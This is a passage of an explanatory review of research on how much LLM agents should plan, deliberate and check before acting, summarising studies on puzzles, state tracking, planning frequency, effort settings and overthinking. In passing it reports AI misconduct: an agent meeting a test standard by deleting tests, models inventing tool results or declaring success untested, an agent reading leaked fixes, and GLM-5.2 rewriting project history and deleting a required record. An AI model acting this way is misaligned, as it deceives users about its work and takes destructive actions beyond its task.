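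Newer models do better still on some problems, though their plans are often longer than necessary. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked models for the shortest full solution to 4 × 4 sliding puzzles in one reply, without tools. On puzzles that needed 10 to 40 moves, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each succeeded in all 960 attempts, but found a shortest solution in 26.7%, 24.0% and 10.1% of them respectively. On a separate set that needed 50 or 60 moves, all three solved every puzzle, but Astra's solutions averaged about 71 moves more than necessary.

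Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56% of the main set. Of its 422 failures, 389 were sequences of legal moves that didn't end at the goal, so checking each move for errors would have missed them.

Cheng and Ling chose puzzles with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. Greedy choice causes trouble when the player has to make the position look worse to improve it later, which these puzzles never require. Even the perfect scores therefore don't settle the dispute with Wang and colleagues.

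Models do worse when they have to plan from pictures. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as untangling ropes or fencing in a moving cat, with a new picture after every action. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49.8% of these planning tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.8%, and every other model in 8% or less. In an earlier version of the benchmark, people scored at least 83% on every task.

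All 13 models did better on questions about similar scenes, where Astra scored 59.5%. But the scenes weren't identical and the questions were easier to get right by luck, so the gap doesn't measure planning ability alone. Some of the failures may come from misreading the pictures.

### Dead ends and impossible goals

To avoid a trap, an agent has to recognise which states it can still reach after an action. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models (up to 27 billion parameters) 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. They found that two separate abilities best explained the pattern of right answers. The first is judging whether an action is allowed and what it changes, and the second is recognising what is reachable and what must happen on the way to the goal.

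Huang and colleagues model the chance of a right answer as the product of two probabilities, one for judging single actions and one for judging what is reachable. If a model has a 90% chance on one and 20% on the other, it answers correctly 18% of the time, and perfecting the stronger ability would raise that only to 20%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the judgement of single actions but barely affected the judgement of what is reachable. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for listing visited states and dead ends, but seven of eight models did no better overall with the files than with ordinary reasoning.

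Sometimes the right answer is that no plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports 1,800 runs with four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it planned without acting. But the systems rarely recognised that a goal was unachievable, and an agent with this weakness will give its user a confident plan for an impossible task.

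### Losing track of the state

A good plan also fails if the agent is wrong about the state of the task. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) examined whether the agent's picture of the task goes wrong before its actions do, or after. Their agents moved objects between containers, found their way through locked doors, or chained tools together. After every action, the agent updated a written record of the state, which the researchers compared with the true state in the simulator. Most tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

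Success fell abruptly as the agents had more to track. In the object-moving task, Haiku always succeeded with five rooms, containers and items, and never with 20 or more. In a finer scan, the drop came at about 14. Song and Cai compare this to water, which changes little as it warms until it boils, but they don't claim that the drop is a phase transition in the strict physical sense.

In 71% to 78% of the failed runs examined near the drop, depending on the task and model, the record became mostly wrong before the agent's first invalid action, typically two steps before. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. Three steps before the invalid action, the record was still 79% to 88% accurate on average.

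The order is partly a result of the design. The part of the agent that chose actions relied on the record, so an error in the record would naturally lead to a bad action soon afterwards. The results also don't support the paper's claim that stronger models hold out longer. The drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for the larger GPT-4o, 14 for the newer Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama-3 70B. Song and Cai tested no frontier model, so the task size at which one would lose track is unknown.

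Lookahead can't repair this kind of failure, because an agent with a wrong record would simulate the future from the wrong starting point. FLARE avoided the problem in the knowledge-graph experiments because the agent was given the true state. An agent doing real work has to check the true state on its own, for example by rereading a file before editing it again.

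## When is more planning worth its cost?

Planning takes time and money even when the plan is good. Dennett's robot thought for too long and was still ruling out irrelevant consequences when the bomb went off, while the greedy agent that hard-coded a date in auth.ts didn't think far enough ahead. Economists and computer scientists were studying how much planning is worthwhile decades before language models existed.

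### Satisficing

Traditional economics assumed that people can calculate which available action is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon questioned whether real people are able to do this calculation.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traces his doubt about the textbook account of decision-making to playgrounds in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two public bodies ran them jointly and argued over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to the textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each, but nobody had a way to measure this. An agent deciding whether to think for another minute has the same difficulty, because it doesn't know how much the extra minute will help.

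Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard and then taking it. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $300,000, without having to estimate what waiting longer would bring. The standard, which Simon calls an aspiration level, rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce.

For the agent working on auth.ts, a natural standard for stopping is that all three tests pass. But the result is only as good as the standard, and the agent could meet a carelessly written one by deleting the tests.

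### The value of a computation

Another approach is to treat thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program should choose which moves to examine by how much examining them was likely to improve its decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) reports that Matheson also made a similar proposal in 1968. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed the idea into a formal theory, which they set out most fully in 1991.

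Their central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as follows:

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the thinking

Here b is what the agent currently believes, and c is one computation it could do next, such as simulating a sequence of moves. The improvement and the cost both include any further computation that would sensibly follow. The agent does whichever computation has the highest value. When none has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that looks best.

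Thinking is worth nothing if it can't change what the agent does. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two kinds of computation to skip: those that take more time than they are worth and those that can't make a difference.

*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) points out that the exact value of more planning is usually too hard to calculate. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. Suppose an agent expects fix A to score 6 and fix B to score 5, and each encouraging simulation of B raises B's estimated score by 0.8. One simulation can't change the agent's choice, because it would raise B only to 5.8, but two could raise B to 6.6. An agent using the shortcut considers only the next simulation, so it stops immediately.

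Hay and colleagues show that the shortcut errs in only one direction. Whenever it recommends more thinking, the optimal policy would think more too, but it often stops too early. They also prove a limit on how much thinking can be worthwhile:

average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ cost of one computation

If a task has a maximum payoff of 10 and the agent's best option yields 6 on average, perfect information could add at most 4. If each computation reduces the payoff by 0.3, the optimal policy performs at most about 13 computations on average. A particular run can take more, because the evidence may keep alternating between favoring one option and favoring another.

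The theory worked in at least one game, Othello. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it to choose which positions a program examined. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions in the same way, and it examined far fewer of them.

Deciding whether to think is itself thinking, however, which creates a regress. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original decision. They suggest looking for the best program that a given machine can run, instead of the best deliberation for each decision. Such a program may contain a rough habit that works well on average but is sometimes wrong. Training is a natural way to give a language model such habits.

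### Planning advantage and planning cost

Paglieri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language-model agents. They describe the agent as three policies. At step t, the agent has its existing plan p_(t−1) and its context c_t, which holds the latest observation and the history.

- **Decision policy, φ(d_t | c_t, p_(t−1)).** This chooses d_t, which is 1 if the agent writes a new plan and 0 if it keeps the old one. The vertical bar means "given".
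- **Planning policy, ψ(p_t | c_t, p_(t−1)).** This writes the new plan, p_t.
- **Acting policy, π(a_t | c_t, p_t).** This chooses the action, a_t, in light of the current plan.

The same model decides whether to plan, writes any plan and chooses the action. Its decision about planning is shown by whether its reply begins with a plan or contains only an action.

The planning advantage is the amount by which a new plan is expected to improve on the old one:

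A_plan = E[V(c_t, p_t) − V(c_t, p_(t−1))]

V is the future reward the agent can expect if it carries on with a given plan. E means the average over the new plans that the model might write. The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

C_tokens is the cost of writing the plan and grows with its length. C_latency is the cost of the delay. C_noise is the harm done by changing plans too often, which Paglieri and colleagues write as

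C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k sets how much instability matters. If every plan is perfect, Q is 1 and frequent planning does no harm of this kind. The worse the plans, the more each extra round of planning hurts.

The agent should plan when the expected advantage of planning, A_plan, is greater than its cost, C_plan. Planning is more likely to meet this condition when the old plan is out of date. A detailed plan goes out of date faster than a general one, and an unexpected event can make either useless. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, treats planning as deciding how much reasoning, searching and checking to do before acting.

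### A worked example

Suppose a task is worth 10 and an agent has a 60% chance of success if it starts work immediately. Each round of planning subtracts 0.3 from the net payoff, and each test subtracts 0.2. These figures are invented.

| Step | Chance of success | Gain | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Second plan | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
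| Test instead of second plan | 0.66 → 0.85 | 1.9 | 0.2 | +1.7 |

An agent should make one plan and then run the test, because a second plan would mostly repeat what it already knows.

The test does so well because it can show that the plan is wrong. In the 66% of cases where the plan would have worked, the test doesn't change the outcome. In the other 34%, it exposes the mistake, and the agent then succeeds a little over half the time, which adds 19 percentage points to the success rate.

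The answer depends on the cost of planning and the first plan's chance of success. If planning cost only 0.05, the second plan would be worth making too. If the first plan already had a 98% chance of success, the test could gain at most 0.2, which is equal to its cost.

A real agent doesn't have these numbers. It would have to estimate how much a plan it hasn't written yet will help.

### How often should an agent plan?

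Paglieri and colleagues measured the effect of planning frequency on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, without extra training. The model played two games. One was Crafter, a simple survival game in the style of Minecraft with 22 achievements to unlock. In the other, which the researchers built, the agent has to reach a target in a network of points but sees only the connections near its current position, so it can run into dead ends.

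They told the agent to plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never to plan. Each setting ran on 100 randomly generated versions of each game. These are three of the Crafter results:

| Frequency of planning | Score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps gave the best score. Planning at every step took more than three times as many tokens and lost most of the benefit. Performance in the network game also peaked at an intermediate planning frequency.

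Paglieri and colleagues also counted how often the agent in the network game backtracked, meaning that it returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most and succeeded less often than agents that planned less. The agent that never planned also backtracked often. They conclude that a plan keeps behaviour consistent, while constant replanning makes the agent keep switching plans.

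That is plausible, but the fact that backtracking accompanies lower scores doesn't show that it caused them. Paglieri and colleagues suggest other contributors, including longer contexts that dilute the model's attention to what matters.

The paper calls the best frequency a "Goldilocks" zone and reports the same trend in two other models and in TextWorld, a set of text adventures. But the results varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game when it never planned or planned roughly once, at the start. Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter and TextWorld the more it planned. Gemini also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, but partly because it confused the marker for a plan with markers from its own training. The evidence against planning at every step is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular middle frequency, and some models did best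 with almost no planning.

A fixed schedule is crude because an agent may need a new plan two steps after the last one or not for another twenty. Paglieri and colleagues instead tried letting models decide when to plan, using prompts such as "plan only when necessary", but the models often ended up either always planning or never planning.

### Training a model to choose

Since prompts didn't work, they trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the choice. The training had two stages.

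In the first, the small model learned from 1,024 games of Crafter played by the 70B model, which planned every 2 to 12 steps, depending on the game. The 70B model used 16 planning prompts, so the examples covered many styles of plan. The small model learned to reproduce the plans and the actions, including at steps where the larger model had acted without planning. For comparison, another copy of the small model learned from the same games with the plans removed.

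In the second stage, the model was trained on Crafter by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress in the game. Some copies were trained only this way, without the examples. The table lists the scores of all the small models.

| Training | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Examples only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Examples, then practice | 0.298 | 0.387 |

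Without examples, planning made the agent perform worse, and the agent wrote almost 11,000 tokens a game. With examples and practice, planning raised the score from 0.298 to 0.387. During practice, the agent also began to plan less often and write shorter plans.

The fully trained small model slightly beat the best score of the untrained 70B model (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens. But this comparison favours the small model, which had studied the larger one's games and then practised the same game. The comparison with 0.298 is fairer, because both agents had the same base model and learned from the same actions. It still doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing when to plan, because none of the trained agents planned on a fixed schedule. Some or all of the gain may come simply from planning.

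Practice modestly improved how the agent handled its plans. GPT-5 mini judged whether the agent completed each plan within 15 steps and, when it replaced one, whether it had a good reason, such as a monster appearing. Completed plans rose from 16% to 20%, and justified replacements from 35% to 41%. If the two groups don't overlap, as Paglieri and colleagues imply, about two plans in five after practice were neither finished in time nor replaced for a good reason.

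The role of cost is also less clear than it looks in the formula, which subtracts the cost of each plan's tokens from the reward. Paglieri and colleagues first tried penalising frequent planning, long replies and invalid actions, but they removed the penalties because these often made agents stop planning altogether. In a separate experiment, they penalised each token of a plan. The agents planned less and wrote shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed.

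Their explanation is that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write its plans down. Another reading is that written plans help a model learn the game more than they help it play. Either way, if an agent can plan less without losing points, some of its earlier plans weren't worth making.

Written plans were also useful because people could replace them with their own. With human-written plans, the trained agent completed Crafter by collecting a diamond after about 20 attempts, which it never managed alone. It also followed human-written plans more reliably than the versions that had skipped a stage of training.

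The experiments are limited mainly by their small models and game worlds. Crafter waits while the agent thinks, so delay does no harm. The agent also never calculates the planning advantage. Training only rewards it for playing well, in the hope that it will learn when to plan. This is close to what Russell and Subramanian recommended, but it means a planning habit learned in Crafter may not suit other work.

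### Evidence from newer models

Work on newer models uses different tests but supports the claim that more deliberation isn't always better. Otani and colleagues, for example, found that full plans did as well as step-by-step ones on lookup tasks.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of GPT-5.6, at different effort settings. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons and, in an agent, also affects how much it plans and how many tools it calls. Changing it is different from changing how often an agent plans, so the results are only indirect evidence about Paglieri and colleagues' finding.

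Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but not always. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at its "high" setting and 73 at the next setting up. At the higher setting, it solved five tasks it had failed at "high" but failed eight it had solved there. Each task ran only once per setting, and a check with repeated runs found such losses about as often as chance would produce them, so they are weak evidence that extra effort does harm. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

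The evidence on cost is stronger. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so extra effort did not improve the success rate. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol, the average cost of such a task on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

Turning reasoning off wasn't reliably cheaper. On the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6-luna cost more than four times as much without reasoning as it did at low effort, and averaged 21.5 model calls rather than 5.4.

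Some of the extra effort went into checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both ends of the effort scale, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. A check that finds nothing can still be worth doing if there was a real chance it would find a problem.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from looking up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro left the correct fixes in the code's history. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its "xhigh" setting. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

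They also put a price on delay, which cost nothing in Crafter:

total cost = bill + w × N ÷ (3600 × r)

The waiting time in hours is N ÷ (3600 × r), where N is the number of tokens the model writes and r is the number it writes per second. The value of an hour, w, is $33.54, the average US wage. At 50 tokens per second, for example, 10,000 tokens take 200 seconds and add about $1.86. For GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost at every setting compared. The formula counts all the time the agent works as lost to the user, so it overstates the cost for someone who does something else meanwhile.

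### Who should decide how much to think?

Sun and colleagues also asked models to choose their own effort level after reading the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. Paglieri and colleagues similarly failed to get models to time their planning well through a prompt. A task description often doesn't reveal how hard the task will be.

A simple rule did better. The agent starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. This is satisficing, with the check as the aspiration level. The results below compare this rule with always using the highest effort on Terminal-Bench.

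| Model | Success at highest effort | Success with the rule | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

The higher success rates are less impressive than they look, because the rule allows a second attempt and counts a task as solved if either succeeds. Two attempts at high effort might do as well or better, at a higher price. The savings are the more useful result, though four of the eight models cost more under the rule on Terminal-Bench. The rule also needs a reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded, which much ordinary work doesn't have.

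Other researchers adjust effort within a task. *ARES* (2026) trains a small separate model to predict the lowest sufficient reasoning level for each step. An agent browsing the web, for example, might need little reasoning to open an address but much more to navigate a complicated site. The method used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens than high effort at every step, with little loss of success. Low effort at every step did significantly worse, and choosing levels at random didn't preserve accuracy either, so using fewer tokens without losing much accuracy depends on identifying the steps that need more reasoning.

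*Don't Overthink It* (2026) proposes a method that needs no training. The model generates several possible next actions independently, and how much they agree indicates whether the step needs more thought. If they all match, more thinking is unlikely to change the choice, so by Russell and Wefald's reasoning it is worth little. But a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Most models in Wunderlich's car wash test wrongly chose to walk every time, and a controller that relied on agreement would not have made them think again.

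## What happens when agents think instead of acting?

After editing auth.ts, an agent can run the tests or reason about what they would do. Reasoning is sometimes faster, but the agent can convince itself that a test will pass when it won't. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li et al., 2025) calls this choice the reasoning-action dilemma and defines overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use essential outside feedback. By this definition, an agent can think for a long time without overthinking, as long as it then checks its conclusions.

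### Three patterns of overthinking

Cuadron and colleagues ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fan and colleagues used the same set of real software faults to test written plans. Cuadron and colleagues analysed 4,018 trajectories (their results section says 3,908) and describe three patterns.

Analysis paralysis is planning without acting. One agent had to add a "skip-checks" option to a program. It listed 20 steps, said it was confident in its comprehensive approach, and ended the run without carrying out any of them.

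Rogue actions are dependent actions that an agent issues together, without waiting for results. For example, one agent had to register a component with Sphinx, a documentation tool. It edited a file and, in the same reply, requested two more commands, one to confirm the edit and one to rerun the script that reproduced the fault. If the edit had failed, the other two commands would have been pointless.

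Premature disengagement means quitting a task based on an imagined outcome. One agent got an error that app.py was missing and, instead of looking for the file, apologised that it couldn't solve the problem without outside help and stopped. An agent makes the same mistake when it assumes its fix works and declares success without testing it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each trajectory, with no indication of whether the fix had worked, and scored it for overthinking from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 3 means the agent kept interacting with its environment, and 8 to 10 means it relied entirely on its own reasoning.

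Models with higher average scores solved fewer issues. Each extra point was associated with a solve rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others.

### Choosing the less overthought attempt

For their most practical result, Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 several times at low reasoning effort and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score.

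| Method | Issues solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Less overthought of two low-effort attempts | 27.3% | $800 |
| Least overthought of three low-effort attempts | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One attempt at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The paper's abstract says that this improves performance by almost 30% and cuts costs by 43%, but these figures use different baselines. The 30% is relative to a single low-effort attempt, which costs half as much, and the 43% is relative to high effort, which solved slightly more issues. The $800 also excludes the cost of the judge.

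Still, the score clearly helped to pick the better attempt. At least one of the two attempts succeeded on 32% of issues, which is the most that any method of choosing between them could reach. Choosing at random would have reached about 21%. If each attempt succeeds 21% of the time, both succeed on about 10% of issues and exactly one on about 22%. To reach 27.3%, choosing by score must have picked the successful attempt in almost four out of five cases where only one succeeded.

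But the judge was choosing between finished attempts, so this part of the study didn't test whether making an agent think less improves its results. Suppose one agent misreads the code, gets stuck, writes a long plan and quits, while another finds the fault quickly. The judge would rightly prefer the quick attempt, but the first agent's misreading caused both its long plan and its failure.

### Does overthinking cause failure?

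Difficulty alone can cause an agent both to think for longer and to fail. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), an agent that controlled a robot thought longest after surprises, such as a jam or two measurements that contradicted each other. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, found that all its agents took longer on harder tasks. Those whose working time rose least did worst, so taking longer over a hard task can be a sign of skill.

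Cuadron and colleagues tested all the models on the same benchmark, but more of it is hard for a weak model. Small models had higher overthinking scores than large ones from the same family. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to make sense of their surroundings and fall back on their own reasoning, which would make overthinking a result of weakness. The comparison of two attempts by o1 at the same issue is better evidence because the model and issue are the same, but one attempt may have had worse luck early on.

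The judge's instructions add to the problem. One example gives the maximum score of 10 to an agent that announces success without having applied its fix. Such an attempt has failed almost by definition, so the score partly measures failure. Another example, with the comment "Stuck in a loop is good," gives 0 to an agent that applies the same fix three times and gets the same error each time. That agent is stalling, but it scores 0 because it waits for feedback.

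The check against human judgement was also weak. Four experts scored 20 trajectories, but the reported correlation of 0.8 is based on only four averages, one for each model. A random ranking of four models would agree with the experts at least that well one time in six.

Two results suggest that too much thinking wasn't the main problem. At low effort, o1 had a higher average overthinking score than at high effort, 2.77 against 2.43. (The paper puts the difference at 35%, but these scores give 14%.) When o1 at high effort could request tools through its built-in function-calling format instead of in ordinary text, it solved 47.7% of issues instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of what the judge marked as overthinking may therefore have been difficulty with the harness. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole gain, because it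 helped o1 much less on another benchmark.

The correlation is real and useful for choosing between attempts, but it is weak evidence that these agents would have succeeded if they had thought less.

### More interaction or more thought?

A better way to test thinking against acting is to give an agent more of each and compare the results. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thinking vs. Doing* with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They used 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. They argue that thinking only reorganises what an agent already has in its context, while acting can bring in new information. For example, an agent booking a hotel can reason at length about the listing it has open, but it won't find a better hotel without looking at other listings.

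Some thinking was plainly useful. The agent completed 14.8% of tasks when it only chose actions and 23.8% when it reasoned briefly before each one. Shen and colleagues then spent additional computation in three ways:

- They told the agent to think again before each action.
- They had it propose several actions at each step and took the most common one.
- They asked it to check again whenever it declared the task finished, after which it could go on acting.

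Having the agent check again raised success to at least 28%. The other two methods gained less than 3% for a similar amount of computation. Extra thinking before a step changed the agent's action only 15% of the time, and mostly reordered the same subtasks. In one run, the agent had stopped because it saw the address it was looking for. When it checked again, it noticed that the task was to change the address, and carried on.

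The gain from checking is about three tasks out of 62, though this is an average over repeated runs. The comparison also isn't purely between thinking and acting, because asking the agent to check again is asking it to think, just before a mistake becomes final. Too many checks made the agent abandon correct answers.

Taking more actions didn't automatically help either. Shen and colleagues trained versions of the agent with different limits on the number of steps and tested them on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites.

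| Step limit in training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 55.8% |
| Always 10 | 59.1% |
| Always 30 | 45.2% |
| Raised gradually from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

The agent with a fixed limit of 30 steps began exploring aimlessly. The agent whose limit rose gradually learned to go back and try another page when the first one lacked the answer. It also wrote less reasoning per step as its runs grew longer.

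*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) describes mazes that a model can't solve by thinking alone, because it has to flip a switch to find out what the switch does. Kimi and Qwen models wrote over 20 times as many tokens as a Claude model for each new tile they discovered, and covered more of the maze, but each solved one maze while Claude solved four. Claude's thinking was also badly timed. Its median reasoning was 579 tokens long after a move that made progress and only 234 after a move that changed nothing, when it most needed to reconsider.

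A model can even make up the results of its tools. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 made correct plans in 93.6% of planning problems, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. But on a test of correct tool use, R1 scored 16.2% and GPT-4o 89.2%, apparently because R1 tended to invent data when it had no real results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, scored 86.5% on the same test, so reasoning alone doesn't explain R1's low score.

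### The gap between knowing and doing

An agent trained by Shen and colleagues had to find a software project created in 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that the project didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. Researchers call it the knowing-doing gap when a model states the right conclusion and then acts against it.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a simple game. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several coloured buttons, each of which pays a random reward around its own average. A standard strategy, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried, so the player doesn't settle too early on one that started well.

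Gemma 2 27B had to write out this strategy, calculate the values and then press a button. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet when the calculation was correct, the model pressed the button it had identified only 21% of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. This resembles the four-in-a-row players that Chen and colleagues studied, which wrote out lookahead and then ignored it.

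Thinking less would not have closed this gap. In a ten-button game, the Gemma 2 models tried only a quarter of the buttons without written reasoning, while the 27B model tried 65% with it. Training with rewards made the smallest model explore more, and allowing it more reasoning tokens during that training improved its results. When Schmied and colleagues made the 27B model try every button once before choosing freely, it did almost as well as the UCB strategy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests avoiding the gap by having the model write its strategy as a program for the computer to run.

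Gemma 2 is an old, fairly small model, and pressing buttons is very different from ordinary work. More recent evidence is mixed. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) used tasks that all required an outside tool. A version of Qwen3-235B that answers without extended reasoning often recognised that it needed the tool but didn't call it. This mistake was 42.6 percentage points more common than calling the tool without recognising the need. In the reasoning version of the same model, the difference was 2.0 points.

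The gap seems harder to close in *STOCKTAKE*, where Deb and Krishnan (2026) had agents manage stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Each week the agent saw signs of hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, wrote down what it believed was happening and placed an order. Shipping a unit by sea cost $4 and took three weeks, flying it in cost $15, and each unit of missed demand cost $20.

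Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. But their scores for controlling costs ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. A score of 0 matches a fixed ordering rule that ignores every warning sign, and 1 matches a program that calculates probabilities from the same signs. Two of the four models did worse than the fixed rule. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had diagnosed a problem correctly, and they appear from their records to have spent more on protection than it was worth.

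However, an agent can know that the port is congested without knowing how much to order. Schmied's model had already worked out which button to press, while these agents had only diagnosed the problem. The program they competed against also had the simulation's exact probabilities, which the agents had only as a description in words. The agents may therefore have fallen short partly because they didn't know what to do, rather than because they failed to act on what they knew.

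A similar doubt applies to *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning included the right next step but the final decision didn't follow it. The model often listed several acceptable treatments and then asked for more information instead of choosing. Listing the right option doesn't show that the model knew it was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one.

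### Do newer models still overthink?

The problem has shrunk since o1, at least in coding. For recent agents, more reasoning usually raises success rates up to a point and then mostly adds cost.

The older results were less favourable. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. (This is weaker than the result Sun and colleagues cite from it, since a failure to improve can also be a tie.)

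In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a perfect program on the first try in 5 of 18 runs at high effort and in 16 of 18 at the next higher setting, according to *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised the share of five-task episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, reaching 100% in both versions. These tests are small, with 18 to 20 runs per setting. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that higher effort improved only some measures of performance but clearly increased token use.

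A flat result can also mean that the task was too easy. Claude Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026). It already had full marks on both tasks at its default setting, so extra reasoning could not raise its score.

At higher effort, agents now also take more actions rather than thinking in place of acting. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that its average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at "xhigh", as the agent took more steps, many of them checks. Those steps can do damage. GLM-5.2 passed one task at lower effort. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed a record that the task required it to keep.

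*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best causal evidence, because the researchers changed an agent's reasoning while it worked. The agent ran on Kimi K3, a model whose full reasoning is visible. At every turn, another model marked passages that repeated earlier material or added nothing, and the researchers deleted them before Kimi K3 chose its action. In a separate condition, they deleted all of the reasoning. The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified and on MCP-Atlas, which requires agents to find and use unfamiliar tools.

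| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Kimi K3 needed its reasoning, but on the coding tasks it could do without two-fifths of it. Deleting that surplus didn't noticeably raise success, which suggests that it wasn't causing failures. The experiment doesn't test every kind of overthinking, because it removed only repetition and padding. Any confident but mistaken prediction of what the code would do would have stayed in.

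Zeng and colleagues also varied Kimi K3's effort setting. Raising it from low to high increased the model's success rate across their benchmarks from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising it further to the maximum brought no measurable improvement, and 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same.

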